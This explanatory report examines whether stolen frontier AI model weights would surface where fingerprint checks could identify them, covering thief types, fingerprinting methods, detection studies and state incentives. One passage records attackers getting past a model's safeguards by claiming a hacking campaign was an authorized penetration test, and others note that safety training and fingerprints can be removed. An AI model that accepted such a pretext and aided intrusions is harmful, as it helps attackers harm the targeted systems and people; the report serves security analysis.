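# Whether Stolen Frontier Model Weights Would Surface Where a Fingerprint Could Be Checked

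## Stolen model weights and how a fingerprint could identify them

Weight theft is the copying of a trained AI model's weights without its developer's permission. The weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large language model, that training adjusts to improve the model's performance, and they are stored in a file that can be copied like any other. A fingerprint is any feature of the weights or the model's behavior that can show that a suspect model derives from a particular original. A developer could use one to prove that somebody else's product is a copy of its model, but someone has to be able to run the check, and a thief who keeps the model on a closed network prevents outsiders from doing so. How often a stolen model would be available to check depends largely on who took it and why.

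The question matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available when their developers made them.

### What the thief gets

Frontier models are expensive to train and fairly cheap to run. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Training produces the weights, so a thief who has them skips the data collection and the months of computing.

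According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the layout that determines how the weights fit together. The study put the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Developers find the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. Despite the low price per token, a home computer can't run a frontier model, because the weights take up terabytes. States and large companies own suitable servers or can rent them, but a lone employee with a copied file may have nowhere to run it.

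A running copy of a stolen model answers as the original does, but without the controls that the developer built around the original. When a paying customer sends a prompt, it goes to the developer's servers, where the developer can tie it to an account, screen it for misuse, log it and, if necessary, close the account. Those controls are not in the weights file. The thief runs the copy on their own computers, so the developer sees no prompts, has no account to close and cannot recall the file. The weights do include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the file can undo it with further training. RAND calls it "eminently feasible" to abuse a stolen model "without restrictions or monitoring".

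In distillation, a company copies the abilities of another model by training its own model on that model's outputs, without taking the weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), US agencies said that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. The distilling firm has to send its prompts through the developer's service or through someone who has access to it, so the developer's logs can record the campaign as it happens. The developer has no such record of how stolen weights are used, which is why a fingerprint is worth having.

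### Who might steal weights

Five kinds of thief would use stolen weights differently. A state intelligence service may break into the developer's network. A company working with a state may receive what the service took, or get the state's help with its own theft. Criminal groups steal for money. An insider, meaning an employee or contractor with legitimate access, may sell the weights or take them to a new employer. Another insider may publish them on principle, perhaps believing that nobody should keep such a model private.

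RAND sorts attackers by capability into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs, and OC2 covers professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts. OC3 covers large criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders. OC4 covers routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can carry out more than a hundred of them a year. OC5 covers the rare, top-priority operations of the most capable of these groups and agencies. Each category includes the abilities of those below it. The table places the five thieves on this scale, though the placement of the company working with a state is an inference from the definitions.

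| Thief | Nearest RAND category |
|---|---|
| State service | OC4, or OC5 for a top-priority operation |
| Company working with a state | OC3 alone, OC4 or OC5 with the state's help |
| Criminal group | OC3, or OC2 for an opportunistic attempt |
| Insider who sells the weights or takes them to a new employer | OC3 |
| Insider who leaks on principle | OC3 |

RAND's scale measures how hard a thief is to keep out. It puts criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees in one category, OC3, because defending against either takes a comparable investment. The grouping is much less useful for predicting whether a stolen model will surface. An insider who posts the weights online and one who quietly gives them to a new employer are both OC3, but only the first lets anyone test the model.

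Real cases may also fit more than one row. RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, including bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", in which an outside organisation gets its own person hired. Such an insider steals with an employee's access, and the file ends up with a state or a rival firm.

### Planted and natural fingerprints

A planted fingerprint is one that the developer adds on purpose. Suppose a developer teaches its model, late in training, to answer the meaningless prompt "violet anchor nine tundra" with "the ferryman counts to forty". No ordinary user is likely to type that prompt, and an unrelated model would be very unlikely to give that reply. If the developer later types the prompt into someone else's chatbot and gets the planted reply, the chatbot very probably runs on the developer's weights or on something made from them.

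Natural fingerprints are traces that ordinary training leaves in a model's weights unintentionally. Training starts from random numbers, so when two companies separately train models of the same design, even on similar text, the numbers in matching positions of the models' main blocks of weights are almost unrelated. Training a stolen model a little further changes most of its weights only slightly. An investigator can therefore compare the weights in matching positions of the suspect file and the original. The correlation should be near zero for independent models and near one for a lightly altered copy. A thief can reorder the weights without changing what the model does, so a serious test has to allow for reordering.

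To use the secret prompt, a tester needs query access, the ability to send chosen prompts to the suspect model and read its replies. To compare the numbers, the tester needs file access, a copy of the suspect weights.

Either kind of fingerprint can identify stolen weights only if three conditions hold. First, the weights must surface, meaning that someone outside the thief's control gets access to the files, can query the model, or obtains a usable record of its outputs. Second, someone must run the check, which requires a reason to suspect this model among thousands, as well as the secret prompt or the original weights, which developers have good reason to guard. Third, the test must be reliable enough to rule out a false match with a model from which the suspect does not derive. Distillation makes this third condition harder to meet, because a model trained on another's outputs can pick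 up its phrasing and sometimes its name, so a chatbot that calls itself Claude may never have contained any of Claude's weights.

Because each condition depends on the one before, the chance of identification is a product:

P(identified) = P(surfaces) × P(someone looks, if it surfaces) × P(reliable match, if someone looks)

As a hypothetical example, if a stolen model has a 10% chance of surfacing, a surfaced model has a 50% chance of being checked, and the check succeeds 99% of the time, the thief faces about a 5% chance of identification. A perfect test would barely change that figure, while doubling the chance that the model surfaces would double it. Better fingerprints improve only the check's success rate, and the thief has most control over whether the model surfaces.

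### The public record of weight theft

As of December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) knew of no "confirmed, publicly documented" theft of model weights. Their *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, notes other breaches at technology companies, such as the one that exposed Microsoft's email.

Two years earlier, a RAND study had counted one irreversible leak of a model that was then among the best in the world, and perhaps a second, citing press coverage of Meta's LLaMA and of a model from the French developer Mistral. The two statements are consistent if theft means taking weights from a developer that was keeping them to itself. Meta had already given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral had given its model to an early customer; in both cases the leaked copy came from people outside the company. Bengio and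 colleagues may define theft differently, but on this reading both statements are correct, and the leaks are evidence about what happens after weights escape more than about how well developers guard them.

Several incidents from the autumn of 2026 come closer, the nearest being a pair of break-ins at Fireworks AI, a company on whose platform other firms run and train models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a well-known, financially motivated criminal group was behind the first attack, which Fireworks discovered on October 6. Later that month, intruders got into a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and from there into Fireworks' own development systems. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the company's November bulletin, says they reached billing records and, for a few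 customers, secret keys, parts of datasets and unfinished model weights. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data.

So criminals have gained access to a victim's model weights, and the victim has admitted it, but this may not count as a theft of frontier weights. 杨 names neither the customers nor the models, and intruders who can open a file have not necessarily copied it. The weights were probably not the target, since the same account describes the attack as "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal credentials for AI models and resell the access, leaving the victim with the bill.

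An insider case followed within days of the first Fireworks break-in. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer over a recorder that staff found in an executive conference room on September 30, about two days after someone put it there. The charge concerns intercepted conversations, and Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, quotes the company as having "no indications" that the engineer took model weights, source code or customer data. If the allegation is true, an employee of a leading developer was spying on it, but the complaint does not establish why, or whether the engineer was working for someone else.

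In September, sellers offered Mistral source code. The company denied any new breach, and the material looked much like code from a leak in May, as Amir reported in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (2026). Source code is the software around a model, so someone who buys only the code still has no trained model to run.

None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights, so the statement by Bengio and colleagues still seems to hold a year later. But this is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and may leave no obvious sign. RAND writes that most advanced persistent threats, which are attacks by skilled and patient intruders, last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security specialists among the 32 experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks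 they knew of had never become public. Those remarks concern hacking in general, but there is no obvious reason why AI companies should be an exception.

Those who discover a theft may not disclose it either. A developer may keep quiet to avoid worrying customers and investors, or because investigators may ask it to. A government that learns of the theft by spying on the thief will want to protect its source. And if the thief runs the model only for its own staff on closed networks, no copy will surface to reveal the theft.

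How much an empty record should reassure anyone can be put as a small calculation. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the record, that a certain kind of theft has happened, and *q* the chance that such a theft would be public by now. If the record is empty, and assuming no false reports, the chance that the theft happened anyway is

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

With an illustrative *p* of 20%, the empty record lowers the figure to about 18% if only one theft in ten would have become public, and to about 2% if nine in ten would have.

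The value of *q* varies from thief to thief. It is above zero even for a state intelligence service because, as RAND points out, a frontier model is so large that an alert developer might notice terabytes leaving its network. It must be close to one for an insider who leaks on principle, because the purpose of that theft is to make the file public. The lack of recorded cases is therefore good evidence that nobody has yet leaked a closely held frontier model to the public, but it does little to show that no intelligence service has one.

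## What kind of access a fingerprint check needs

If a stolen model surfaces, how much an investigator can establish depends on what access they have to it. A copy of the weight file is best. The next best is a service that answers the investigator's own prompts and reports the probability of each token in its answers, followed by a service that returns only text. Old replies to prompts that somebody else wrote are much less useful.

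### The weight file

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a formal test for comparing a suspect file with the original weights. The test starts by assuming that the two models began training from separately drawn random numbers. The tester simulates versions of each model that would be equally likely under that assumption and checks how often they resemble each other at least as closely as the real pair does. This gives an exact p-value, the probability that independent models would be at least this similar. The p-value is valid whatever text either model was trained on, and the test still works after one of the models has been trained much further.

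Access to the weight files is the best way to tell theft from distillation, because a distilled model trained from its own random initial weights should end up with weights unrelated to the original model's.

Accuracy is high on the models researchers have tried. One benchmark contains 60 related pairs of models, including fine-tuned and pruned descendants, and 90 unrelated pairs. *Spanner* (2026) reports that an earlier method, AWM, found all 60 related pairs at a false-match rate of 1%. The newer Spanner method, which also works when the two models divide text into tokens differently, found 58, and one of its two misses may be a labeling error in the benchmark. However, AWM's developers built the benchmark, so it may favor their method. Ninety unrelated pairs are also too few to measure a low false-match rate, because no false matches in 90 tries is compatible with a true rate of about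 3%.

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open models, and every method it tested gave high scores to models built on the same base. The methods differed in whether they could recognize two models of different sizes from the same product line. AWM could not separate such pairs from unrelated ones. Trace, the paper's own measure, could, but on the benchmark of 150 pairs it found only two thirds of the related ones at a 1% false-match rate. A stolen copy shares its base with the original, so what matters here is recognizing a shared base, which AWM can do, rather than a shared product line.

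A match in the weights proves common ancestry, but it does not show who took the file, when, or which of the two models came first. If the original was never released, a copy must have left the developer's control, but it could have gone through a customer or a hosting company, as happened with Mistral's early leak.

A forensic watermark, a signature hidden in the weights themselves, could help identify where a stolen copy came from. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, encoded 128 bits recording the time and place of origin and spread them over randomly chosen weights in a single layer. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, roughly ten novels' worth of text. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits flipped, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole record. A developer that marked the copy in each data center differently could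 learn from a recovered file which copy had leaked. But ten novels is very little training, and Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal. Reading the watermark also requires the file, so somebody who can only send prompts to the stolen model cannot check for it.

File tests can fail if the thief merges the model with another, rearranges its weights or changes its architecture. *Independence Tests for Language Models* offers a second test for these cases, which matches the models' internal activity instead of their weights but, unlike the first, doesn't give exact p-values. Deliberately removing fingerprints can defeat a check at any level of access.

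### Queries that return token probabilities

To write each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model then picks one. Some commercial services return these probabilities with the text, or at least those of the 20 or so most likely tokens. They are useful to a tester because two models that give the same answer may have assigned it very different probabilities.

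Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, built a natural fingerprint from such differences. They chose 300 pairs of tokens and, for each pair, searched for a prompt that makes the original model slightly prefer one token to the other as the first token of its reply. The preference is slight on purpose, since an unrelated model has no particular reason to lean the same way. They then put the 300 prompts to a suspect model and counted how many preferences agreed. A suspect counts as a derivative if the share that agrees is at least

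μ + zσ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of that share among models known to be unrelated, and z sets how strict the test is. The derivatives that escaped detection had mostly lost a good deal of general ability, so a thief who escaped the same way would be left with a worse model.

Training order also leaves a trace, because language models remember text from late in training better than text from early on. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) took passages from a developer's training data, obtained the probability that a suspect model gave to each, and checked whether later passages scored higher. If the developer shuffled its data at random, an independent model's scores would correlate with the training order only by chance, so the test yields an exact p-value. They tested more than 40 modified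 versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and all but six gave p-values of about one in 100 million or less.

A match at this level shows that something derived from the original is producing the answers, but not where that model runs. A reseller may quietly forward its customers' prompts to the developer's service, in which case the tester is querying the original and nobody has stolen any weights. The developer can rule this out by searching its logs for the test prompts.

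### Queries that return only text

When a service hides its token probabilities, a tester can estimate them by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Hu and colleagues sent each of their 300 prompts 100 times and counted the first tokens of the replies. They lost little accuracy but needed 30,000 queries instead of 300. Those queries took about 28 minutes on a laboratory's own machine, but they are much harder to run on a service that limits requests or monitors for unusual ones.

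Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, needed only 20 queries. They asked the suspect model ordinary questions, such as mathematics and coding problems, and fed its replies to the original model, which can assign a probability to each token of any text. They scored the same replies with a few public models for comparison. If the pattern of scores is closer to the original model's than to the public models', the suspect is probably a derivative.

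*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes the weaker record of text-only tests to randomness, because the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. Scoring the text with the original weights avoids much of this problem. Yang and colleagues' method found 87% or more of the derivatives for five of the six original models they used, and 54% for the sixth, Llama 3.1. HuRef, which tests the weight file, found 89 to 92% across all six. Fine-tuning and merging weakened the signal, and the researchers recommend their method as "supporting technical evidence rather than definitive proof".

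### Ten secret prompts

Planted fingerprints work with text alone too, and a small example shows how much evidence they can give. Suppose a developer has taught its model set replies to ten secret prompts and will declare a match if a suspect gives at least three of them. If the suspect gives each reply with probability *p*, the chance of a match is

P(3 or more) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 3 to k = 10

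where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of ten. Take an unrelated model that gives each set reply by accident once in 1,000 tries. It reaches three or more about 1.2 times in 10 million. Now take a stolen copy in which each planted reply has survived later training with probability one half. It reaches three or more about 94.5% of the time.

Requiring three matching replies out of ten is a compromise. If one were enough, the test would identify 99.9% of stolen copies, but about 1% of unrelated models would also match. If the developer required all ten, only about one stolen copy in 1,000 would match. A match on secret prompts should also indicate copied weights rather than distillation, because a distiller who never sent those prompts wouldn't have the set replies to train on.

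The formula assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, but they may well be linked, because the developer plants all ten replies in the same way and further training that overwrites one may overwrite the rest. In the extreme case, retraining has a 50% chance of wiping out all ten and otherwise leaves them all intact. Each reply still survives with probability one half, but the test now succeeds only half the time, and adding more prompts would not help. A hidden instruction that the service's operator puts before every prompt could also disturb all ten replies at once.

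Experiments suggest that light fine-tuning can erase a fingerprint. In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) planted fingerprints in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using two older methods, then lightly fine-tuned the models. On both Llama models, fine-tuning on any of three datasets removed every planted reply. Their own method did better, but its lowest score, 62%, was not far above the 55% of a model with no fingerprint. Guessing would score 50%.

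*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 70 to 80% for one of the same older methods, Instructional Fingerprinting, on Llama 3 with the same three datasets, where Xu and colleagues found zero. The two teams' set-ups must have differed in some way that affected the results. The one-half in the example is therefore only a placeholder, and the true figure could be close to zero or one.

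Hong and colleagues also designed a fingerprint that tolerates partial loss. They chose 192 ordinary questions with two acceptable answers each and edited the model to switch its usual answer on about half of them. The answers, read in a secret order, encode the owner's signature in 24 blocks, and the owner can still recover it if up to eight blocks are wrong. The edit lowered the models' average benchmark accuracy by at most two percentage points. The fingerprint holds up well against scattered losses, but it would fail if retraining changed most of the answers together.

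False matches can be linked as well. If the set replies are all stock phrases, an unrelated model that uses one is more likely to use the others. If the replies always came together, the chance of a false match would be one in 1,000, more than 8,000 times the chance if they were independent. Replies that are unusual and unrelated to one another reduce this risk, but a developer that checks many services must allow for more chances of a false match.

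### Saved outputs, or nothing at all

An investigator may have only text the suspect model has already produced, such as social media posts or a leaked report. Planted fingerprints are no use then, because nobody typed the secret prompts.

The remaining option is to look for traces of the original's training in the text. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two ways. In one, they counted short phrases that the text shared with the training data and checked whether the matches came mostly from late in training. In the other, they retrained the last part of the original model several times on reshuffled data and checked whether the original assigned the text a higher probability than these near-copies did. Depending on the approach, they needed from a few hundred to several hundred thousand tokens. In tests on small models, the retraining approach lost its statistical power once the user had fine-tuned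 the stolen model on only 1% as many documents as the original run contained.

Even a strong result proves less here than in a live test, because it shows only that the text depends in some way on the victim's training run. Someone could have produced the text with an ordinary paid account, or perhaps with a model distilled from the original, without stealing any weights. The investigator therefore needs separate evidence of which machine produced it. A log that includes the prompts would be more useful, because the developer could try scoring the replies as Yang and colleagues do, although they tested only replies to prompts they had chosen.

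An investigator who has neither the model nor its outputs cannot use a fingerprint to confirm even a spy's well-sourced report that a ministry is running a stolen model.

### What only the victim can supply

All these methods compare the suspect with something that normally only the victim has. A weight comparison requires the original weights. Yang and colleagues also need them to score replies, and Hu and colleagues need them to find their 300 prompts. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) checks suspects using only their text answers, but it also needs access to the original model to build the fingerprint. The tests based on training order need the developer's training records, and planted fingerprints need the secret prompts.

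An outside agency therefore needs the victim's help, whether it is an intelligence service with a captured file or a regulator testing a foreign chatbot. If the agency doesn't know whose weights it may be looking at, it has to ask several developers. None of them is likely to hand over its weights, since that would create one more copy to steal. An agency with file access could instead give the suspect file to the developer to compare.

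With query access, the developer could instead give the agency a list of prompts and expected answers. For the method of Hu and colleagues, the list would contain 300 prompts and the preferred token for each. Preparing it for a model of 8 billion parameters took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. But such a list can leak. Hu and colleagues found that a thief who knew the prompts could evade the test completely, while one who knew only the general method almost always failed.

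The agency may also want more than the developer's word. Hong and colleagues point out that a claimant who chooses the secret key after seeing a model's answers could make any model appear to carry the claimant's signature. They therefore have the owner register the key with a trusted timestamping service before releasing the model. For tests based on training order, Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing the order of only some of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles, so that a third party can repeat the test.

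If the victim sells access to its model, an outsider can use the public service as a partial substitute. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, collected obscure factual questions that an official service answers the same way every time, even if wrongly. They then put these questions to services advertised as offering the same model. In tests on 16 commercial services, they flagged all 155 cases in which they had swapped in another model of similar or lower price, and none of the 16 genuine cases.

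This would let an agency look for leads cheaply, at about 67 cents per check even for GPT-6 Astra. But Fang and colleagues test whether a service behaves like the official one. A retrained copy of stolen weights could behave differently, while an honest reseller would pass. And if the thief took an unreleased model, there would be no public service to compare with.

### From test models to a stolen frontier model

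The published detection rates come from conditions that are kinder to the tester than a real case would probably be.

| Study and access | Original models | Queries per suspect | Derivatives detected | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, token probabilities | Five, 135 million to 8 billion parameters | 300 | 87.5–96.7% | 0–0.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, text only | The same five | 30,000 | 81.2–98.4% | 0–1.5% |
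| Yang and colleagues, text only | Six, 7 to 20 billion parameters | 20 | 54.2–100% | 3%, set as the limit |
| Hong and colleagues, text only, planted | Three, 3 to 8 billion parameters | 192 | 100% | None on the three unmarked originals |

The most obvious difference is size. If a frontier model's weights take up terabytes at two bytes each, the model has at least 500 billion of them, 25 times as many as the largest model in the table. This may matter less than it seems, because Hu and colleagues got similar results when they extended their test to models of 14 and 20 billion parameters. In the study of training order by Kuditipudi and colleagues, the four weakest results in one model family all came from its smallest members.

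Retraining is a bigger concern. The suspect models in these studies are mostly popular public variants or ones that the researchers fine-tuned briefly. A company that wanted to turn a stolen model into its own product could train it for months on new text, perhaps in another language. The best evidence on such heavy retraining comes from Kuditipudi and colleagues, who tested an open model that had been trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens after the stretch of training they were trying to detect. They still found the trace, with a p-value below one in 10,000, but only after querying 256 million tokens. A foreign provider might well notice or block that much traffic from one customer.

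The service may also make the check harder by putting hidden instructions before each prompt, looking up documents to help with the answer, or sending different prompts to different models under one name. Yang and colleagues tested the first two and found that the signal held up well. But if only some prompts reach the stolen model, the tester sees a mixture of answers from different models, and a test designed for a single model could miss the stolen one.

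The false-match rates are also less certain than they look. Hu and colleagues tested hundreds of unrelated suspect models, but all were variants of the study's other base models, so they represent only a handful of separate origins. Hong and colleagues report false-match rates only for the unmarked versions of their own three models. Before accusing a foreign company, a developer would want to run the same test on many independently trained models, especially ones from that company's country that were trained on similar text.

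None of these studies covers a frontier-size model that a company has retrained heavily and put behind its own service. The detection rates in the table are probably too high for such a model. The results for weight files should carry over better, because hidden instructions and query limits make no difference to someone who has the file.

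## What different thieves would do with the weights

The thief's purpose determines whether an investigator ever gets the access these tests need. Selling or publishing the model gives strangers access to it. Most other uses expose only what the thief makes with the model, such as code, reports, or a second model trained on its answers.

### Uses that keep the model out of sight

The victim of a cyberattack sees very little of the model behind it. In July 2026, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), attackers spent four days on Taiwanese government systems with a tool that ran up to eight AI agents. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They got past the model's safeguards by telling it the attack was an authorized penetration test. The Israeli firm Dream, which described the attack, could not determine which model they had used.

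A defender may recover commands or malicious code that the model wrote, but those are replies to the attacker's prompts. Because an AI agent reads files on the network it breaks into, the defender might get around this by leaving a secret prompt in a decoy document and watching for the planted reply. This would work only if the agent answered somewhere the defender could see.

Intelligence analysis gives outsiders even less to examine, because both the source documents and the finished reports can stay secret. The security company Recorded Future thinks China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) is likely using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek for intelligence work. Its report *Artificial Eyes* bases that judgment on a defense contractor's claim to have supplied such a model, not on any test of the model.

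Propaganda is an exception, since it has to reach foreign readers. According to *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, the PLA appears ready to use AI to greatly expand its information manipulation. If a thief used a stolen model to write propaganda, investigators could collect the text. But a careful thief would probably use a free model instead, because propaganda hardly needs the best one.

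Weapons designers can also work in secret. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) mentions a senior engineer on two Chinese fighter jets whose team uses DeepSeek. This is publicly known because the engineer disclosed it.

A model inside a weapon is easier to get at, because an enemy can capture the weapon. In *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) expect a well-equipped attacker with a captured device to extract something from it, possibly the usable weights. However, terabytes of weights do not fit in a drone. Cheung and Lau cite experts at a PLA artillery academy who consider even DeepSeek's R1 too large for small autonomous vehicles. A captured drone would more likely carry a small model trained on the stolen model's outputs than the stolen weights themselves.

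AI research may be the easiest use to hide. The thief's own researchers could have the stolen model write code, plan experiments and generate training data, and nobody else would need access to it.

### Uses that reach outsiders

A thief can also train a new model on the stolen one's outputs and sell the new one. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* calls this "take and transfer" and warns that Chinese companies could use it to offer similar abilities at much lower prices. Customers could then query the new model while the stolen file stayed on a private server.

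Neither a weight comparison nor secret prompts would be likely to link a distilled model to the original. The developer's logs would not record the thief's queries either, because the thief would be querying a private copy. A thief who took the shortcut of shrinking or retraining the stolen model itself would be easier to catch, because the resulting model would be built from the original's weights.

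Resale exposes the weights to at least one other party, since a buyer will probably want proof that the file is real. A government buyer has its own reasons to keep quiet. A seller who wants many customers has to be less discreet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip out a model's safeguards and redistribute it at scale.

A public service gives query access to anyone who can open an account. An ideological release gives file access to everyone.

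### Why a state might keep the model to itself

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a state would gain little by selling access to a stolen model. A country like Russia has too few AI chips and too small an operation to match OpenAI's prices. A stolen model that was not available elsewhere might be profitable at first, but its developer would probably respond by releasing its own best model at a lower price. Selling the weights to other states might bring in $100 million or more, but Banerjee doubts that they are worth much to those states when free models are only a few months behind.

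Banerjee puts a higher value on an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If a developer had a private model that made its research go five times as fast, a lagging country that stole it could use it in its own laboratories and might overtake everyone else. Publishing the model or serving it to the public would cause that country diplomatic trouble, because the developer could prove the theft by typing in a secret phrase. Developers would also tighten their security after a theft, so the thief might get only one chance.

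All this comes from a blog post that Banerjee dictated in seven minutes and polished for an hour. It offers reasoning but no evidence about what any state has done. The diplomatic point seems sound to me as a matter of incentives, but the argument about prices depends heavily on the choice of Russia.

A company that needs revenue has better prospects than Banerjee's example suggests, because Chinese providers already undercut American ones and a thief has no training costs to recover. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the cost of a hacking test of 100 million tokens at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Much of that difference may come from the design of the models, so moving a stolen Claude to a Chinese data center would not by itself make it as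 cheap as DeepSeek.

A thief would not always have to compete with the original model. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, describe proxy services that resell access there at scale. A Chinese company could meet some of the demand for Claude there with a stolen copy, but it would be taking a large risk when it could keep the copy private and sell a model trained on its outputs.

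A state that shares the model with contractors may want secrecy just as much, but it has less control. Private companies won most of the PLA's DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found, and every contractor with a copy of the weights could leak it. Lee describes a hacking contractor whose customers included both the PLA and China's Ministry of State Security. The group had been operating since 2018 by the time the US Justice Department seized its domains in August 2026. So contractors get exposed, but it can take years. A cautious state could keep the weights in one place and only let contractors send prompts to the model.

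A thief with little computing power could probably still run the model, at least for ordinary office work. Suppose 1,000 analysts each use 100,000 tokens a day. At half a cent per thousand tokens, the upper end of RAND's estimate, their combined use would cost $500 a day. The thief also needs enough hardware to load the model, but two terabytes of weights would fill the memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each, which a state could easily get.

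AI research needs far more computing because the thief has to run many copies of the model and also train new models. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops* that Chinese labs work under significant computing constraints, and Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* describes shortages of computing and energy as a bottleneck in many parts of the country. The use Banerjee values most is therefore the hardest for a thief with little computing. A state in that position might have to bring in a company with large data centers, and a criminal group might have to rent servers, either of which would put the weights on machines that somebody else runs.

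### How militaries run the models they already have

Procurement notices give some idea of whether an army could run a large model for itself. Over six months in 2025, Cheung and Lau found dozens of notices for DeepSeek-based tools on the PLA's purchasing website, a small number for a site that posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters could not verify all of the tenders, according to the Taipei Times (2025), but in its own review it also found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei's AI chips.

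One of the biggest contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company that builds its systems mainly on Huawei processors and is eligible for classified work. PLA researchers also want models that run close to the battlefield, so the models still work when jamming cuts the connection to a data center. Some of these systems are in trials, though Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent" and list limited computing power among the unsolved problems.

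The evidence from Russia is thinner. *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, a February 2026 study from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that Russian developers adapt Chinese and Western open models for military use in "on-premise, tightly controlled environments". Wildeford and Bearman cite the study as evidence of "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to other networks, but CSIS does not claim that the systems are air-gapped. An on-premise model runs on its owner's machines, which may still be connected to the internet.

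CSIS also reports that Russian military assessments put language processing at levels 1 to 3 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness. No certified military language-processing tools were in use, and wider use of language models was still only a forecast. Image recognition was much further along, but it usually relies on much smaller models.

The two studies suggest that internal-only use is feasible, especially for China, which has suppliers with domestic chips and clearance for secret work. Neither study documents a large language model on an isolated network. Both show that outsiders can learn about military AI without access to it. Cheung and Lau used procurement notices and published research, and CSIS used military journals, official media and Telegram channels.

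The PLA has no reason to hide that it uses DeepSeek, a domestic model that anyone can download, and its contractors have good reason to advertise the fact. But a purchasing notice would not name a stolen American model. The PLA would also have to run the stolen model without the developer's help, and that model might need much more hardware than DeepSeek.

Secrecy also depends on the people who use the model. Russia banned the chat service Discord in 2024, but CSIS reports that many soldiers kept using it through private connections because they had nothing comparable. If a stolen model were much better than the approved tools, staff might take it, or at least its outputs, outside the network where it was supposed to stay.

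### Free models, distillation and the motive to steal

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train away its safeguards, so these models already offer a thief much of what stolen weights would. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* finds that Russia builds on models such as Llama and Qwen rather than competing at the frontier. A military satisfied with such models has little reason to attempt a difficult theft.

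How much a thief would gain depends partly on how far free models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier, and it grows daily until a better open model appears.

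Other measurements give longer lags. *Open-weight models*, by the AI progress research group Epoch AI, collects several of them, and *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
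| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, undated | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, undated | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The lag in general ability is currently about three months, by a reasonable estimate, but it is probably longer in hacking, which a state may care about more. The gap between scores on public and private benchmarks is another reason to treat the estimate with caution, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

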